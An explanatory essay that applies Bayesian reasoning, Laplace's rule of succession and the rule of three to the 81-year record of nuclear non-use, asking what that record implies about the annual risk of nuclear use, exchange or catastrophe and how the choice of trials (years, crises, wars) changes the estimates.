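# What eighty years of nuclear non-use implies about the risk of use

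## The record since 1945 and how an absence can count as evidence

The United States set off the first nuclear explosion in New Mexico on July 16, 1945. It dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on August 6 and another on Nagasaki on August 9. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since, a period of 81 full years by December 2026. In 1945 only the United States had the bomb. By 1968 all five permanent members of the UN Security Council had it (Preble, *80 Years with the Bomb*, 2025), and India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan bring the present number to nine. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the nine held 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

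The subject came up again in the autumn of 2026. The United States was at war with Iran, and a site linked to Iran's nuclear program lay under a mountain, probably too deep for ordinary bombs. In October, President Trump told an interviewer that he would not use a nuclear weapon in that war, according to Reuters' *Trump says US may need to strike Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (2026). In early November, Cook wrote in *What a US nuclear strike on Iran's Pickaxe Mountain could look like* (2026) that a nuclear strike there was very unlikely and would be the first since Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

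People draw opposite conclusions from the same 81-year quiet run, an unbroken period in which the feared event has not happened. Chatham House's *Eighty years on from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the world should not forget* (2025) calls the absence "miraculous" and says the danger is growing. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The less worried respondents pointed to how long deterrence has worked. How strong a conclusion those years can support depends on which event has not happened, and on some fairly simple probability.

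### Which event has not happened

"Nuclear war" is a loose term. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the cryptographer Martin Hellman openly uses "nuclear war", "major nuclear war" and "failure of nuclear deterrence" interchangeably, while granting that a nuclear war could stay limited. This is harmless for many purposes, but it is a problem when interpreting an event-free record, because the events differ in how often they have happened and how likely they are.

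The broadest definition is wartime use, meaning the detonation of a nuclear weapon against a military or civilian target in a conflict. Tests and accidents do not count, but some cases are hard to classify. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) gives the example of a state that detonates a small weapon high over international waters, calls it a test, and damages the electronics of an adversary's warships nearby. The report does not try to settle such cases and counts any detonation outside a state's own territory as use. That rule works for the report's imagined crises in 2029, but applied to the past it would count Britain's tests in Australia in the 1950s as nuclear use, and the record would no longer show 81 years of non-use.

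An exchange is narrower, since at least two nuclear-armed states must use their weapons against each other. A nuclear catastrophe is nuclear use that kills at least 10 million people, the threshold Williams and colleagues chose for their survey. Wellerstein (2020), in *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, finds that estimates of the dead from the 1945 bombings cluster around two totals: 110,000, from US government and military work in the 1940s, and 210,000, from Japanese and international scientists in the 1970s. He sees no good reason to choose a figure between them. Even the higher total is only about 2% of the catastrophe threshold.

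So the historical count is zero for catastrophe and for exchange, and one or two for wartime use, depending on whether two bombings three days apart are one event. In a 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks run by the Forecasting Research Institute, some teams started from zero events and others from one or two. One team remarked that the choice could change the answer by a factor of ten or more. Estimates also varied widely with the event being forecast. For the period to 2030, the median superforecaster gave 4% to a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people in a single event, 0.5% to nuclear weapons killing over a tenth of humanity, and 0.001% to their reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people. Anyone who quotes "the risk of nuclear war" without naming the event could therefore be off by a factor of thousands.

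None of these things has happened since August 1945, but that record is better evidence about some of them than about others. An exchange or a catastrophe requires a wartime use, so neither can be more probable than wartime use. Any upper limit the record puts on the probability of wartime use therefore applies to the worse events too. The chance of an exchange is the chance of a first use multiplied by the chance that the victim or its ally replies in kind. If first use had a 1% chance each year, and one use in ten drew a nuclear reply, the annual chance of an exchange would be 0.1%. Eighty-one years without use are evidence about the 1% but not about the one in ten, because there has been no first use for anyone to answer.

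The bombings of 1945 don't help much with that missing number either. Japan had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the Carnegie Endowment researchers add that Japan did not know such weapons existed, so the threat of them could not have forced a surrender beforehand. That leaves expert judgment. At three workshops in 2024, the same researchers asked 36 experts to estimate the chance of each step of escalation in hypothetical crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. In about two-thirds of cases, the answers implied that the most likely endpoint of a nuclear war was the adversary's first regional use and the least likely was strikes on a US state. That is mildly reassuring, but for one of the China scenarios, estimates of the chance of all-out war differed by twenty orders of magnitude.

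### A coin tossed once a year

Hellman treats each year as a coin toss, where heads means nuclear war and tails means none. He starts in 1955, when both superpowers had thousands of warheads, and by the time he wrote he had 66 tails in a row. Counting years without wartime nuclear use since August 1945 gives 81. Each toss is a trial, one occasion on which the event could have happened. The chance of heads is the annual risk, the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before.

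Dividing heads by tosses gives an estimate of zero out of 81 for that chance, and hardly anyone thinks the risk is zero. *What Are the Odds* (2013), an article in the *Nonproliferation Review*, calls classical statistics "woefully inadequate" when data are this scarce and instead uses Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. The prior is the set of probabilities a person gives to the possible levels of risk before considering the record. The likelihood is the probability of seeing this record if a given level of risk were true. Multiplying the two for each level, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%, gives the probabilities the person should assign after considering the record.

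Suppose someone has drawn the coin from a bag of three, with chances of heads of 0.1%, 1% and 10%. (This range comes from Hellman, who puts the annual risk at around 1% and thinks it probably lies between 0.1% and 10%.) An observer who has no idea which coin it is gives each a probability of one third.

| Chance of heads per toss | Chance of 81 tails in a row | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
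| 0.1% | 92% | 33.3% | 67.5% |
| 1% | 44% | 33.3% | 32.4% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 33.3% | 0.01% |

Eighty years without nuclear use have almost ruled out the 10% coin, and the average risk, weighted by belief, has fallen from 3.7% a year to about 0.4%. But the tosses have done little to separate the two safer coins. The odds between them started even and now favor the 0.1% coin by about two to one. Reaching ten to one would take about 250 quiet years in total. An observer who initially favored the 1% coin over the 0.1% coin by nine to one would still favor it by more than four to one. This uncertainty matters because a risk of 1% a year calls for very different policies from a risk of 0.1%.

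It also explains why a long calm should surprise people less than it does. If the risk of use is 1% a year, the chance of 81 years in a row without use is 44%. Wars between states show a similar pattern. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) fits a constant-risk model to the wars of 1823 to 2003. Most of the simulated histories contain a lull at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. Under that model, the chance of another war as deadly as the Second World War is 43% per century.

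Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* argues that past frequency is no guide to so rare an event, and that Bayesian updating only refines a person's subjective guess, with no way to decide between one guess and another. The objection is partly right. In March 2022 eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month, and their answers spanned seven orders of magnitude. 81 tosses would not bring people who start that far apart into agreement. But the second column of the table is the same for everyone who accepts the coin as a reasonable model, and where its figures differ enough between coins, the starting point hardly matters. Someone 99% sure of the 10% coin, with the 1% coin as the only alternative, would be only about 4% sure of it after 81 tails. The record can therefore settle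 an argument about high risks, but estimates of low risks depend mostly on the prior.

Hellman's own remedy for the shortage of data is to consider how the coin lands as well as which side comes up. If it drops flat on tails, meaning no nuclear use, every time, it is probably weighted that way. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 it "teetered" on its edge, and he counts that as evidence of a higher risk even though it came down tails. But it is hard to say how great the danger was. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in a hundred.

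### How annual risks add up

Hellman refuses to speak of "the probability of a nuclear war" because the phrase has no meaning without a period of time. If the annual risk is *p*, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − *p*. If what happens in one year does not change the odds in the next, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one event is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An annual risk of 1% therefore comes to about 63% over a century. Hellman calculates that over an 85-year life, a third of a percent a year adds up to 25%, and 3% a year to 92%. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, warns that even an annual risk of one in a thousand adds up over time. The cumulative risk is nearly 10% over a century and passes 50% after about 690 years.

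The formula can also convert a probability over several years into an annual one, which helps when comparing forecasts. The experts whom Williams and colleagues surveyed gave a median probability of 5% for a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, and the superforecasters gave 1%. Spread evenly over roughly twenty years, those are annual probabilities of about 0.26% and 0.05%.

The formula treats *p* as known, but nobody knows it. After 81 tails, the observer with the three coins puts the average risk at about 0.4% a year. Treating that average as the true risk gives a 33% chance of nuclear use over the next century, while calculating the chance for each coin and then averaging gives 27%. The right figure for that observer is 27%, because each further quiet year would be evidence that the coin is one of the safe ones.

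### The argument from the quiet run

People who take comfort from the 81 years are usually making an argument of this form. There has been no wartime use since 1945, so the risk of it in the years ahead is low. To get from the record to the conclusion they need three premises:

1. The past trials were real chances of use.
2. Future trials resemble the past ones.
3. The record reaches the present undistorted.

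Each has to be tested separately, because the arithmetic above comes out the same whether or not they hold.

The absence of nuclear use is evidence about the risk only to the extent that there were real chances for use to occur. The Carnegie Endowment researchers count only a handful of crises since 1945 in which nuclear use was even remotely plausible. If they are right, most of the 81 years barely tested whether nuclear weapons would be used. But some cases do seem to have been real tests, such as the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan, which ended without nuclear use. Bunn describes it as the first large-scale air combat, missile and drone strikes between nuclear-armed states.

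The strictest form of resemblance between past and future is the constant-risk assumption, under which every trial carries the same unknown risk. Hellman uses this assumption even though he doesn't believe the risk was constant in the past. He thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955, though it made up only 0.13% of the time. He argues that nobody can tell when the next such month will come, so a flat average is the best anyone can do. Whether that average applies to the future depends on why nuclear weapons haven't been used since 1945. The reason might be deterrence (restraint produced by fear of what the other side would do in return), a nuclear taboo (a shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is illegitimate, whatever the military gain), or luck. Deterrence and the taboo can weaken, and good luck in the past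 is no reason to expect more of it. Preble thinks it is hard, perhaps impossible, to know for certain what effect the weapons have had.

The record can mislead in two ways. The first is survival selection, which arises when only people who escaped a disaster can examine the record. This problem is slight for limited use, because plenty of historians would survive a single bomb on a battlefield and could record it. It could be serious for a war that left few or no people to look back, because whoever was around to check would find a quiet record however high the risk had been. The second is secrecy. Some of the forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute tournament pointed out that governments may still be keeping some near misses classified, in which case there have been more than anyone outside those governments knows.

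## What the rule of succession and upper bounds give for 81 quiet years

The bag of three coins was a simplification, because the annual risk of nuclear use could be any number from 0 to 100%. In 1774 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace showed how to account for all of these possibilities at once. For now, we assume the risk is constant and count each year since August 1945 as one trial, although we could count crises instead.

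### Laplace's rule

Laplace started from the idea that someone who knows nothing about a probability should treat every value of it as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. The chance of another quiet year is then a ratio of two integrals, as Zabell (1989) explains in *The Rule of Succession*. If the annual risk is *p*, the chance of 81 quiet years is (1 − *p*)⁸¹ and the chance of 82 is (1 − *p*)⁸². Averaging each over all values of *p* gives:

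- 81 quiet years: ∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)⁸¹ d*p* = 1/82
- 82 quiet years: ∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)⁸² d*p* = 1/83

Dividing the second by the first gives 82/83, the chance that the next year is quiet given that the first 81 were. The chance of nuclear use in the next year is therefore 1/83, or about 1.2%. For any number of trials *N* without the event, the same steps give a chance of 1/(*N* + 2) that it occurs on the next trial, which is the rule of succession.

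The same method gives a chance of 82/(82 + *z*) for *z* more quiet years, so the chance of nuclear use is about 11% over the next decade and 55% over the next century. It reaches 50% after 82 years, and the astrophysicist Richard Gott's rule for predicting durations gives almost exactly the same figure.

The rule of succession can also be derived without an "unknown probability" of nuclear use, which may seem an odd idea for a history that happens only once. Zabell describes this version, which two Swiss mathematicians, Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier, found in 1799 and the philosopher C. D. Broad made better known in 1918. Suppose the nuclear age will last some fixed number of years, and every possible count of years with nuclear use, from none to all of them, is equally likely. If those years are equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence, 81 quiet years at the start again give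 a 1/83 chance of use in the next year, however long the age lasts. This version still assumes that a year of nuclear use is as likely to come early as late, which brings back much of the constant-risk assumption.

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. Supposing that the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, he put the odds that it would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to 1. He immediately added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what makes the sun rise. The rule is for people who have only the count. Anyone who also knows something about why governments have held back from using nuclear weapons should use that knowledge. It could move the estimate in either direction, unlike knowledge of the sun, which makes another sunrise more certain.

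### How much depends on the prior

A uniform prior, which treats every level of annual risk as equally likely, implies some strange beliefs. In August 1945, a person with this prior would have put the chance of nuclear use in the coming year at 50% and been 99% sure that the annual risk was above 1%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object to priors of this kind because they put half of their weight on probabilities above 50%, which is hardly ever reasonable for an event that nobody has yet observed.

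The usual alternative is the Jeffreys prior, which weights each level of risk in proportion to 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)) and so puts more weight near 0 and 100% than a uniform prior does. A uniform prior works as if the observer had already seen two imaginary years, one with nuclear use and one without. Adding the 81 real years gives an annual risk of 1/83, or about 1.2%. The Jeffreys prior works as if there had been one imaginary year, counted as half a use and half quiet, which gives 0.5/82, or about 0.6%.

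The uniform and Jeffreys priors, both standard ways to represent ignorance, give estimates that differ by a factor of two. They would nearly agree if the record contained more events. With nuclear use in ten of the 81 years, the uniform prior would give 13.3% and the Jeffreys prior 12.8%. With no recorded events, the numerator consists entirely of the imaginary events that the prior adds. The priors differ even more on the probability that the annual risk is below 0.1%, which after 81 quiet years is 8% under the uniform prior and 31% under the Jeffreys prior.

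Both rule out from the start that the annual risk is exactly zero. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, describe how the biologist Haldane allowed for that possibility in 1932. He gave "it never happens" its own probability, which the paper sets at one half, and spread the rest evenly over all levels of risk. For 81 quiet years, this gives a 1/83² chance (about 0.015%) of nuclear use next year and a 98.8% chance that nuclear weapons will never be used again.

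Few people would accept that second figure for something the United States has already done twice. The figure comes from comparing "never" with a uniform spread of risks, most of which are absurdly high. The 81 years favor "never" by 82 to 1 over that spread, but by only 1.08 to 1 over a constant risk of 0.1% a year. Someone who takes "never" seriously should therefore take a small but real risk almost as seriously.

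Winkler and his coauthors think the prior should reflect what is already known rather than assume ignorance. In their medical example, 167 patients have received a new contrast agent for X-rays and none has had a serious reaction. Doctors know that the old agent caused such reactions in about 15 patients per 10,000. With a prior built around that rate, the estimated risk for the next patient is 0.022%.

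There is no old agent for nuclear weapons, and a best guess alone would not be enough, because the result also depends on how firmly a person holds it. Suppose three people in 1945 all put the annual risk at 1%, but one gives that guess the weight of 10 years of observation, another 100 years, and the third 1,000 years. After 81 quiet years, their estimates are 0.11%, 0.55% and 0.93%, so the highest is about eight times the lowest.

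### The upper bound and the rule of three

Many statisticians would rather avoid priors and ask how high the risk could be before 81 quiet years became a surprise. The convention is to call a result surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening. The highest risk that passes this test solves

(1 − *p*)⁸¹ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/81) ≈ 3.6%.

With 95% confidence, the annual risk has been below about 3.6%. Taking logarithms of both sides of (1 − *p*)^81 = 0.05 gives a shortcut. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small risks the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *p* is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, or 3/81 = 3.7%. Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularized this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended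 it to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. Several published series with no major blood vessel injuries were compatible with very different risks, from four per 1,000 operations to 12 per 100.

The 95% means that if the true risk were above 3.6% a year, a record this quiet would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the risk is below 3.6%, a claim that would require a prior. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, found that the uniform prior is one of only two common "know-nothing" priors that agree with the rule. The Jeffreys prior instead gives 95% probability to a risk below about 2.3%. The choice of 95% is also only a convention, and at 99% confidence the bound rises to 5.5%.

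The 3.6% figure is an upper bound, not an estimate of the risk, and it is higher when the record is shorter. In August 1955, after ten quiet years, the bound would have been 26%, but that was no reason to think the risk in 1955 was 26% a year. Drug safety procedures include a version of this mistake. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators want companies to use the rule of three to assign a frequency to some side effects discovered only after a drug goes on sale. This can make those side effects look more common than they are.

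An upper bound can lead to less cautious decisions than a best estimate, though people sometimes prefer it because it seems cautious. Winkler and colleagues give the example of Smith's newborn daughter Casey, whose test for a rare metabolic disorder was the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives in an experimental screening program. Using the rule of three's upper bound on the false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, compared with 5.3% using the coauthors' best estimate. An officer judging whether a missile warning is real would face a similar problem. Assuming a 3.6% annual chance of attack when the best estimate was 0.6% would make the officer more likely to believe a false alarm.

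Another mistake is to read the three in the rule as a limit on the number of uses in the next 81 years. Tuyl and colleagues show that this limit warrants between 87.5% and 93.75% confidence, and suggest a rule of four instead. The correction would hardly matter for nuclear weapons, because the first use would probably change the risk of a second.

If the risk varied, say from 10% in some years to close to zero in others, the bound still applies to the average over the past. The chance of getting through all 81 years is the product of the chances of getting through each one, and if the average risk had been above 3.6%, that product would have been below 5%. But the bound no longer limits the risk for next year. Laplace noted that if someone changes the coin at every throw, the earlier throws "shed no light upon the future".

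### Which risks the record can tell apart

The table compares five constant risks to show how gradually the evidence builds up, which a single bound does not show. The third column gives the odds for someone who initially considered 0.1% and the risk in that row equally likely. The last column gives roughly how many quiet years, counted from 1945, would bring those odds to 20 to 1.

| Annual risk | Chance of 81 quiet years | Odds now in favor of 0.1% | Quiet years needed for 20 to 1 |
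|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | – | – |
| 1% | 44% | 2 to 1 | 330 |
| 2% | 19% | 5 to 1 | 155 |
| 3% | 8% | 11 to 1 | 100 |
| 5% | 1.6% | 59 to 1 | 60 |

The record is strong evidence against a risk of 5% a year, and that evidence had already reached 20 to 1 by about 2005. A risk of 3% looks doubtful, but reaching 20 to 1 against it would take another two decades of quiet. Distinguishing 1% from 0.1% at 20 to 1 would take about 330 quiet years in total, until the 2270s.

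Progress is so slow because a quiet year has a 99.9% chance under one theory and a 99% chance under the other, so each quiet year shifts the odds by less than 1%. A year with nuclear use would be ten times as likely under the higher risk. If nuclear weapons were used next year, the odds would go from 2 to 1 in favor of 0.1% to almost 5 to 1 in favor of 1%.

### One nuclear war a century

Robert Steward, an Air National Guard officer then studying at the US Air Force's Air University, came to a similar view by counting crises. Steward (2017), in *Assessing The Uncertainty Of Nuclear Deterrence*, identifies three in which he thinks nuclear war was a credible prospect: the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Yom Kippur War of 1973 and the Kargil War between India and Pakistan in 1999. If each had a 10% chance of turning into nuclear war, the chance that none of them would is 0.9³, or 73%, so it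 is unsurprising that none did.

Steward also writes that the record is consistent with one nuclear war every 100 years, but his example gives a lower rate. He uses three crises in about 60 years, each with a 10% chance of escalating to nuclear war, which works out to one war every 200 years. Spread over the full 81 years, the same three crises give one every 270 years. To get one war a century from three crises in 81 years, each would need a 27% chance of escalating, and the chance of avoiding war in all three would be 39%. That is not surprisingly low, and it is close to the 44% in the table for a risk of 1% a year. Steward's claim is therefore right, though he doesn't derive it.

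Steward's assumptions are more doubtful than his arithmetic. He gives all three crises the same risk, although Egypt and Syria had no nuclear weapons in 1973 and the two sides in the Cuban crisis had thousands. He also leaves out any route to nuclear war that doesn't begin with a crisis. And three crises are too few to estimate the risk well. The 95% upper bound is 63% per crisis, so at that confidence level they don't rule out that a crisis is more likely than not to end in nuclear war.

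Adding trials doesn't improve an estimate if they were never real opportunities for the event to happen. Steward describes a 2009 analysis in which Robert Rauchhaus compared pairs of countries year by year, including many pairs with little reason to fight. The data included no war between two nuclear-armed states, and ordinary regression methods break down when one group has no events. Rauchhaus concluded that pairs without nuclear weapons were between 893,000 and 8.5 million times as likely to go to war as nuclear-armed pairs. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller repeated the analysis with a method designed for this problem. They found that pairs without nuclear weapons were between about one-thirteenth and 30 times as likely to go to war, depending partly on whether the Kargil War counted as a war.

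Eighty-one years without a nuclear war have a 44% chance if one occurs every 100 years on average, and a 99% chance if one occurs every 10,000. The quiet years therefore favor the lower rate by a little over 2 to 1, so Steward goes slightly too far in concluding that the evidence cannot distinguish the two.

### Colquhoun's reply to the politicians

The British pharmacologist David Colquhoun did his calculation after 70 years without nuclear use, because he was annoyed by politicians who said this record proved that deterrence works. He counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one event, assumed that such events happen at random, at a constant average rate, and asked what average interval would fit a gap of at least 70 years. His 95% limits were 19 and 2,765 years. If the true average were 19 years, there would be an even chance of another nuclear attack within about 13 years.

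With 81 years, the limits become 22 and about 3,200 years, and at the lower limit there is an even chance of use within 15 years. The lower limit is the rule of three expressed in years instead of yearly risk, with a stricter confidence level. Colquhoun allowed a 2.5% chance of error at each end. GraphPad's *The meaning of "95% confidence" when the numerator is zero* explains that such an interval gives 97.5% confidence when there are no events, because the risk can't be less than zero. A one-sided 95% limit for 81 years is 27 years, or 3.7% a year.

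The upper limit is wrong because it treats the gap since 1945 as if it had ended, when we know only that it has lasted at least this long. A gap that is still open cannot rule out an average gap of a million years. Colquhoun also reports a method, suggested by the statistician Alan Hawkes, that accounts for the gap still being open and gives no upper limit. Colquhoun sees no important difference between the two methods, which is fair for the lower limit he cared about.

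Colquhoun defends the assumption of random intervals on the grounds that wars seem to start at random. This is some support, but nuclear attacks, unlike wars, are too rare to check for the same pattern. When one reader suggested that the risk might have been high during the Korean War and low in the 1990s, Colquhoun replied that there was too little information to justify any other model. That is reasonable for describing the past, but it doesn't show that the same rate applies now.

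His calculation refutes the claim that 81 quiet years *prove* the danger is small, since they are compatible with an average of one nuclear attack every few decades. But those years also count heavily against a risk of 5% a year, so they don't support his further claim that there is no reason at all to think deterrence works well enough. They can't settle whether deterrence is responsible, because that depends on how often countries would have used nuclear weapons without it. If the risk without deterrence would have been 5% a year, something has very probably been holding countries back, but at 1% a year there would have been a 44% chance of 81 quiet years anyway.

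## What should count as a trial

Steward counted three crises and Colquhoun counted 70 years, but both were describing the same absence of nuclear war. Laplace's rule produces a probability from either count, or from a count of days or wars. The rule needs a clear number of similar trials, and history isn't naturally divided into them, so the person doing the calculation has to choose the unit.

### Days, years and decades

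*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates the problem with two imaginary seismologists, Ada and Byron, whose region has gone ten years without an earthquake. Both want to know the chance of ten more quiet years. Ada treats the decade as one trial, and the rule gives her 2/3. Byron treats it as ten trials of a year each and multiplies 11/12 by 12/13 and so on through 20/21, which comes to 11/21, or 52%. They use the same data and formula but start from different priors. Before seeing any data, Ada gave a quiet decade a chance of 1/2, while Byron gave a quiet first year a chance of 1/2, which under the rule gives a quiet decade a chance of only 1/11.

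Sevilla and Erdil estimate a rate instead of counting trials. The rate, λ, is the average number of events per unit of time. If events arrive at random at a constant rate, the chance of none in *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). The prior for λ should not depend on whether time is measured in years or days, and only a prior proportional to 1/λ meets this requirement. This prior gives equal probability to a rate between 0.1% and 1% a year and a rate between 1% and 10%.

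Unfortunately, this prior breaks down when the record contains no events, because it then gives a 100% chance that the quiet will continue. For that case Sevilla and Erdil go back to Laplace's rule, divide the quiet period into *N* parts and let *N* grow without limit. The seismologists' chance of a second quiet decade is (*N* + 1)/(2*N* + 1), which approaches 1/2 as the parts get smaller. More generally, after *T* quiet years, the chance of *t* more is

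*T*/(*T* + *t*).

*Survival Times and Probabilities* derives the same formula with a different prior.

For nuclear weapons, *T* is 81 years, so the chance of use in the next ten is 10/91, or 11.0%. Laplace's original rule gives 10.9% if the trials are years, 11.0% if they are days, and 10% if they are decades, of which eight are complete. After 81 years the unit hardly matters, and describing the same period as 29,600 days adds no evidence. The unit mattered a great deal when the record was short. In August 1946, after one year without nuclear use, the chance of use in the following decade would have been 50% counting in decades, 83% in years and 91% in days.

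### Where 1945 goes in the count

The 11% figure leaves out the two nuclear attacks of August 1945, when the count starts. Sevilla and Erdil recommend leaving out an event whenever the observer chose the start of the period because the event happened then. Their example is pandemics that killed more than 3% of the world's population. Wikipedia lists three, the earliest being the Antonine Plague in the second century. If the record begins with that plague, the plague was certain to be included, so its inclusion is not evidence of how often such plagues occur.

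If a period of *T* years opens with an event and contains *S* events in total, the probability of *t* more years without an event is (*T*/(*T* + *t*))^*S*. If the observer chose the period for a reason unrelated to the events, the exponent is *S* + 1. If the 1945 bombings count as a single event that opens the record, *S* is 1 and the chance of use in the next ten years is again 11%.

This advice fits nuclear weapons less well than plagues, because we know nuclear use was impossible before the first bomb existed, while it is hard to say how far back a reliable list of plagues could go. If the record starts with the test of July 16, 1945, it was not guaranteed to contain an attack, and one came three weeks later. The exponent is then 2, and the chance of use in the next decade rises to 21%. Kipping (2021), in *Black Swans in Astronomical Data*, treats a similar problem this way. An astronomer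 who sees one strange signal and then nothing more estimates the rate from one event in the whole time spent watching, including the time before the signal. Starting the record with Hiroshima but counting Nagasaki as a second event also gives 21%.

Neither way of reaching 21% is very convincing. Counting the bombings separately treats the second as independent of the first, although both belonged to one campaign. Starting the record with the test adds a real event to an imaginary one. Sevilla and Erdil introduced the imaginary event to make the formula work for empty records, then kept it for all records so that one event would not give the same answer as none. But once the record contains a real event, the 1/λ prior works without the imaginary one and gives 11%. The estimate is therefore 11% if either 1945 or the imaginary event counts, but not both, and it depends heavily on that single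 event.

The other obvious start date is August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. That leaves 77 full years, with no nuclear attack to include or exclude, and gives a chance of 11.5% for the next decade. Hellman's start in 1955 gives about 12%. These differences are too small to matter, but the right start date still depends on which event is being estimated. An exchange requires two nuclear-armed states, so the years before 1949 are no evidence about its risk. Wartime use requires only one, so an estimate of its risk should include the earlier years, when the United States got through the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 and 1949 without using its bombs.

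### Counting crises

Counting crises as trials seems more sensible than counting weeks or years, because governments are most likely to consider using nuclear weapons during a crisis. Counting by calendar time gives a quiet week in 1995 the same weight as the worst week of October 1962.

Suppose, for illustration, that there have been 20 grave crises since 1945. Laplace's rule gives a 1/22 chance, or 4.5%, that the next one ends in nuclear use. Twenty crises in 81 years is about one every four years, so the annual risk is about 1.1%, close to the 1.2% from counting years. If crises become twice as frequent, the annual risk doubles to 2.2%, but the estimate from counting years stays at 1.2% because it ignores how often crises occur. The choice of unit therefore matters mainly when we expect the frequency of crises to change.

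Counts of nuclear crises differ, but the exact number matters less than one might expect. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig, 2013) uses 52 "nuclear crisis dyads", or pairs of states. *Survivability Not Superiority* (Higgins et al.) treats the same data as 26 disputes, since each dispute appears once for each side. Steward had three crises. *Threading the Needle* (2025) lists 13 demands in ten confrontations, from Berlin in 1958 to the war in Ukraine, but includes only demands backed by the threat of a limited conventional victory.

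With *N* crises in 81 years, the annual risk is the frequency of crises, *N*/81, multiplied by the risk per crisis, 1/(*N* + 2). That gives 0.7% for three crises, 1.0% for ten and 1.2% for 52. The annual risk changes little because a longer list raises the estimated frequency of crises but lowers the estimated risk of each one, and the two effects nearly cancel. For a government already in a crisis, only the risk per crisis matters, and the rule gives 20% with Steward's list of three and 1.9% with a list of 52.

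A larger problem is that crises vary continuously, and it is often hard to say which of two was more dangerous. Hellman contrasts them with a cooling pump in a nuclear power plant, which either works or has failed. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) classifies crises by whether either side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first and whether leaders can control escalation. The risk is lowest when there is little incentive and good control, as in the 2017 standoff between India and China at Doklam. It is moderate when only one condition fails, as in the Kargil War, where the danger was deliberate first use, and the Cuban missile crisis, where it was loss of control. It is highest when both fail, as in a potential crisis between the United States and North Korea.

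According to the same article, the safest kind of crisis should be common in historical data, because leaders are more willing to enter crises they think are safe. If so, most of the crises in a long list are easy tests, and the most dangerous kind may hardly appear.

South Asia shows how hard it is to decide what counts as a trial. *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (Yusuf and Zeb, 2026) counts the fighting of May 2025 as the sixth militarized crisis between India and Pakistan since both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The standoff of 2001 and 2002 looks like a serious trial, since India mobilized nearly 800,000 troops and Pakistan tested three types of nuclear-capable missile within four days. But neither country keeps its weapons ready for immediate use, and Yusuf and Zeb find no public evidence that Pakistan began to ready its weapons in any of the crises they studied. They prefer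 to speak of "crises in a nuclearized environment rather than nuclear crises per se".

Their evidence is mostly about Pakistan, and preparations could have stayed secret. If they are right, though, the six crises are decent evidence that such confrontations rarely reach the point where a leader must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but much weaker evidence of what a leader would do at that point.

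Counting easy and hard tests equally can seriously distort a forecast. Suppose that 17 of the 20 crises carried almost no risk and only three were real tests, and that the next decade brings three more real tests. Treating all 20 as equal gives a 12.5% chance that at least one of the next three ends in nuclear use. Using only the three real tests gives 43%. The second figure is probably too high, since with so few trials it depends mostly on Laplace's prior, but the first is falsely reassuring because it counts 17 low-risk crises as full tests.

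More data would not remove the need to judge what counts as a trial. The International Crisis Behavior project's *Version 16* covers 512 international crises from 1918 to 2021, most of which had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. The project also has separate lists of "near crises" and of 109 cases, up to 1994, in which one government thought it was in a crisis and its adversary didn't. A researcher could argue for including or excluding many of these.

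### Wars and hostile pairs

Counting wars avoids some of this vagueness. Avey's *Tempting Fate* uses a standard list that has 16 wars between a nuclear-armed state and one without nuclear weapons from 1945 to 2010, including Korea, Vietnam, the Falklands and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. None after 1945 involved nuclear use. Laplace's rule gives a 1/18, or 5.6%, chance of nuclear use in the next such war, or about 1.4% a year at one war every four years.

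Some cases on the list are debatable. Israel may have had only two improvised devices when it fought the Six-Day War in 1967, and another data set excludes Korea because it counts the Soviet Union as a participant. Avey counts each war once, in its first year, which suits his question of why wars begin. This method is a poor fit for studying nuclear use, because the United States had years in which to use a nuclear weapon in Vietnam, while the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 was over quickly. The list also ends in 2010. WTOP's *Nuclear powers entangled in dangerous simultaneous wars* (2025) counted at least five nuclear powers in combat or close to it in May 2025.

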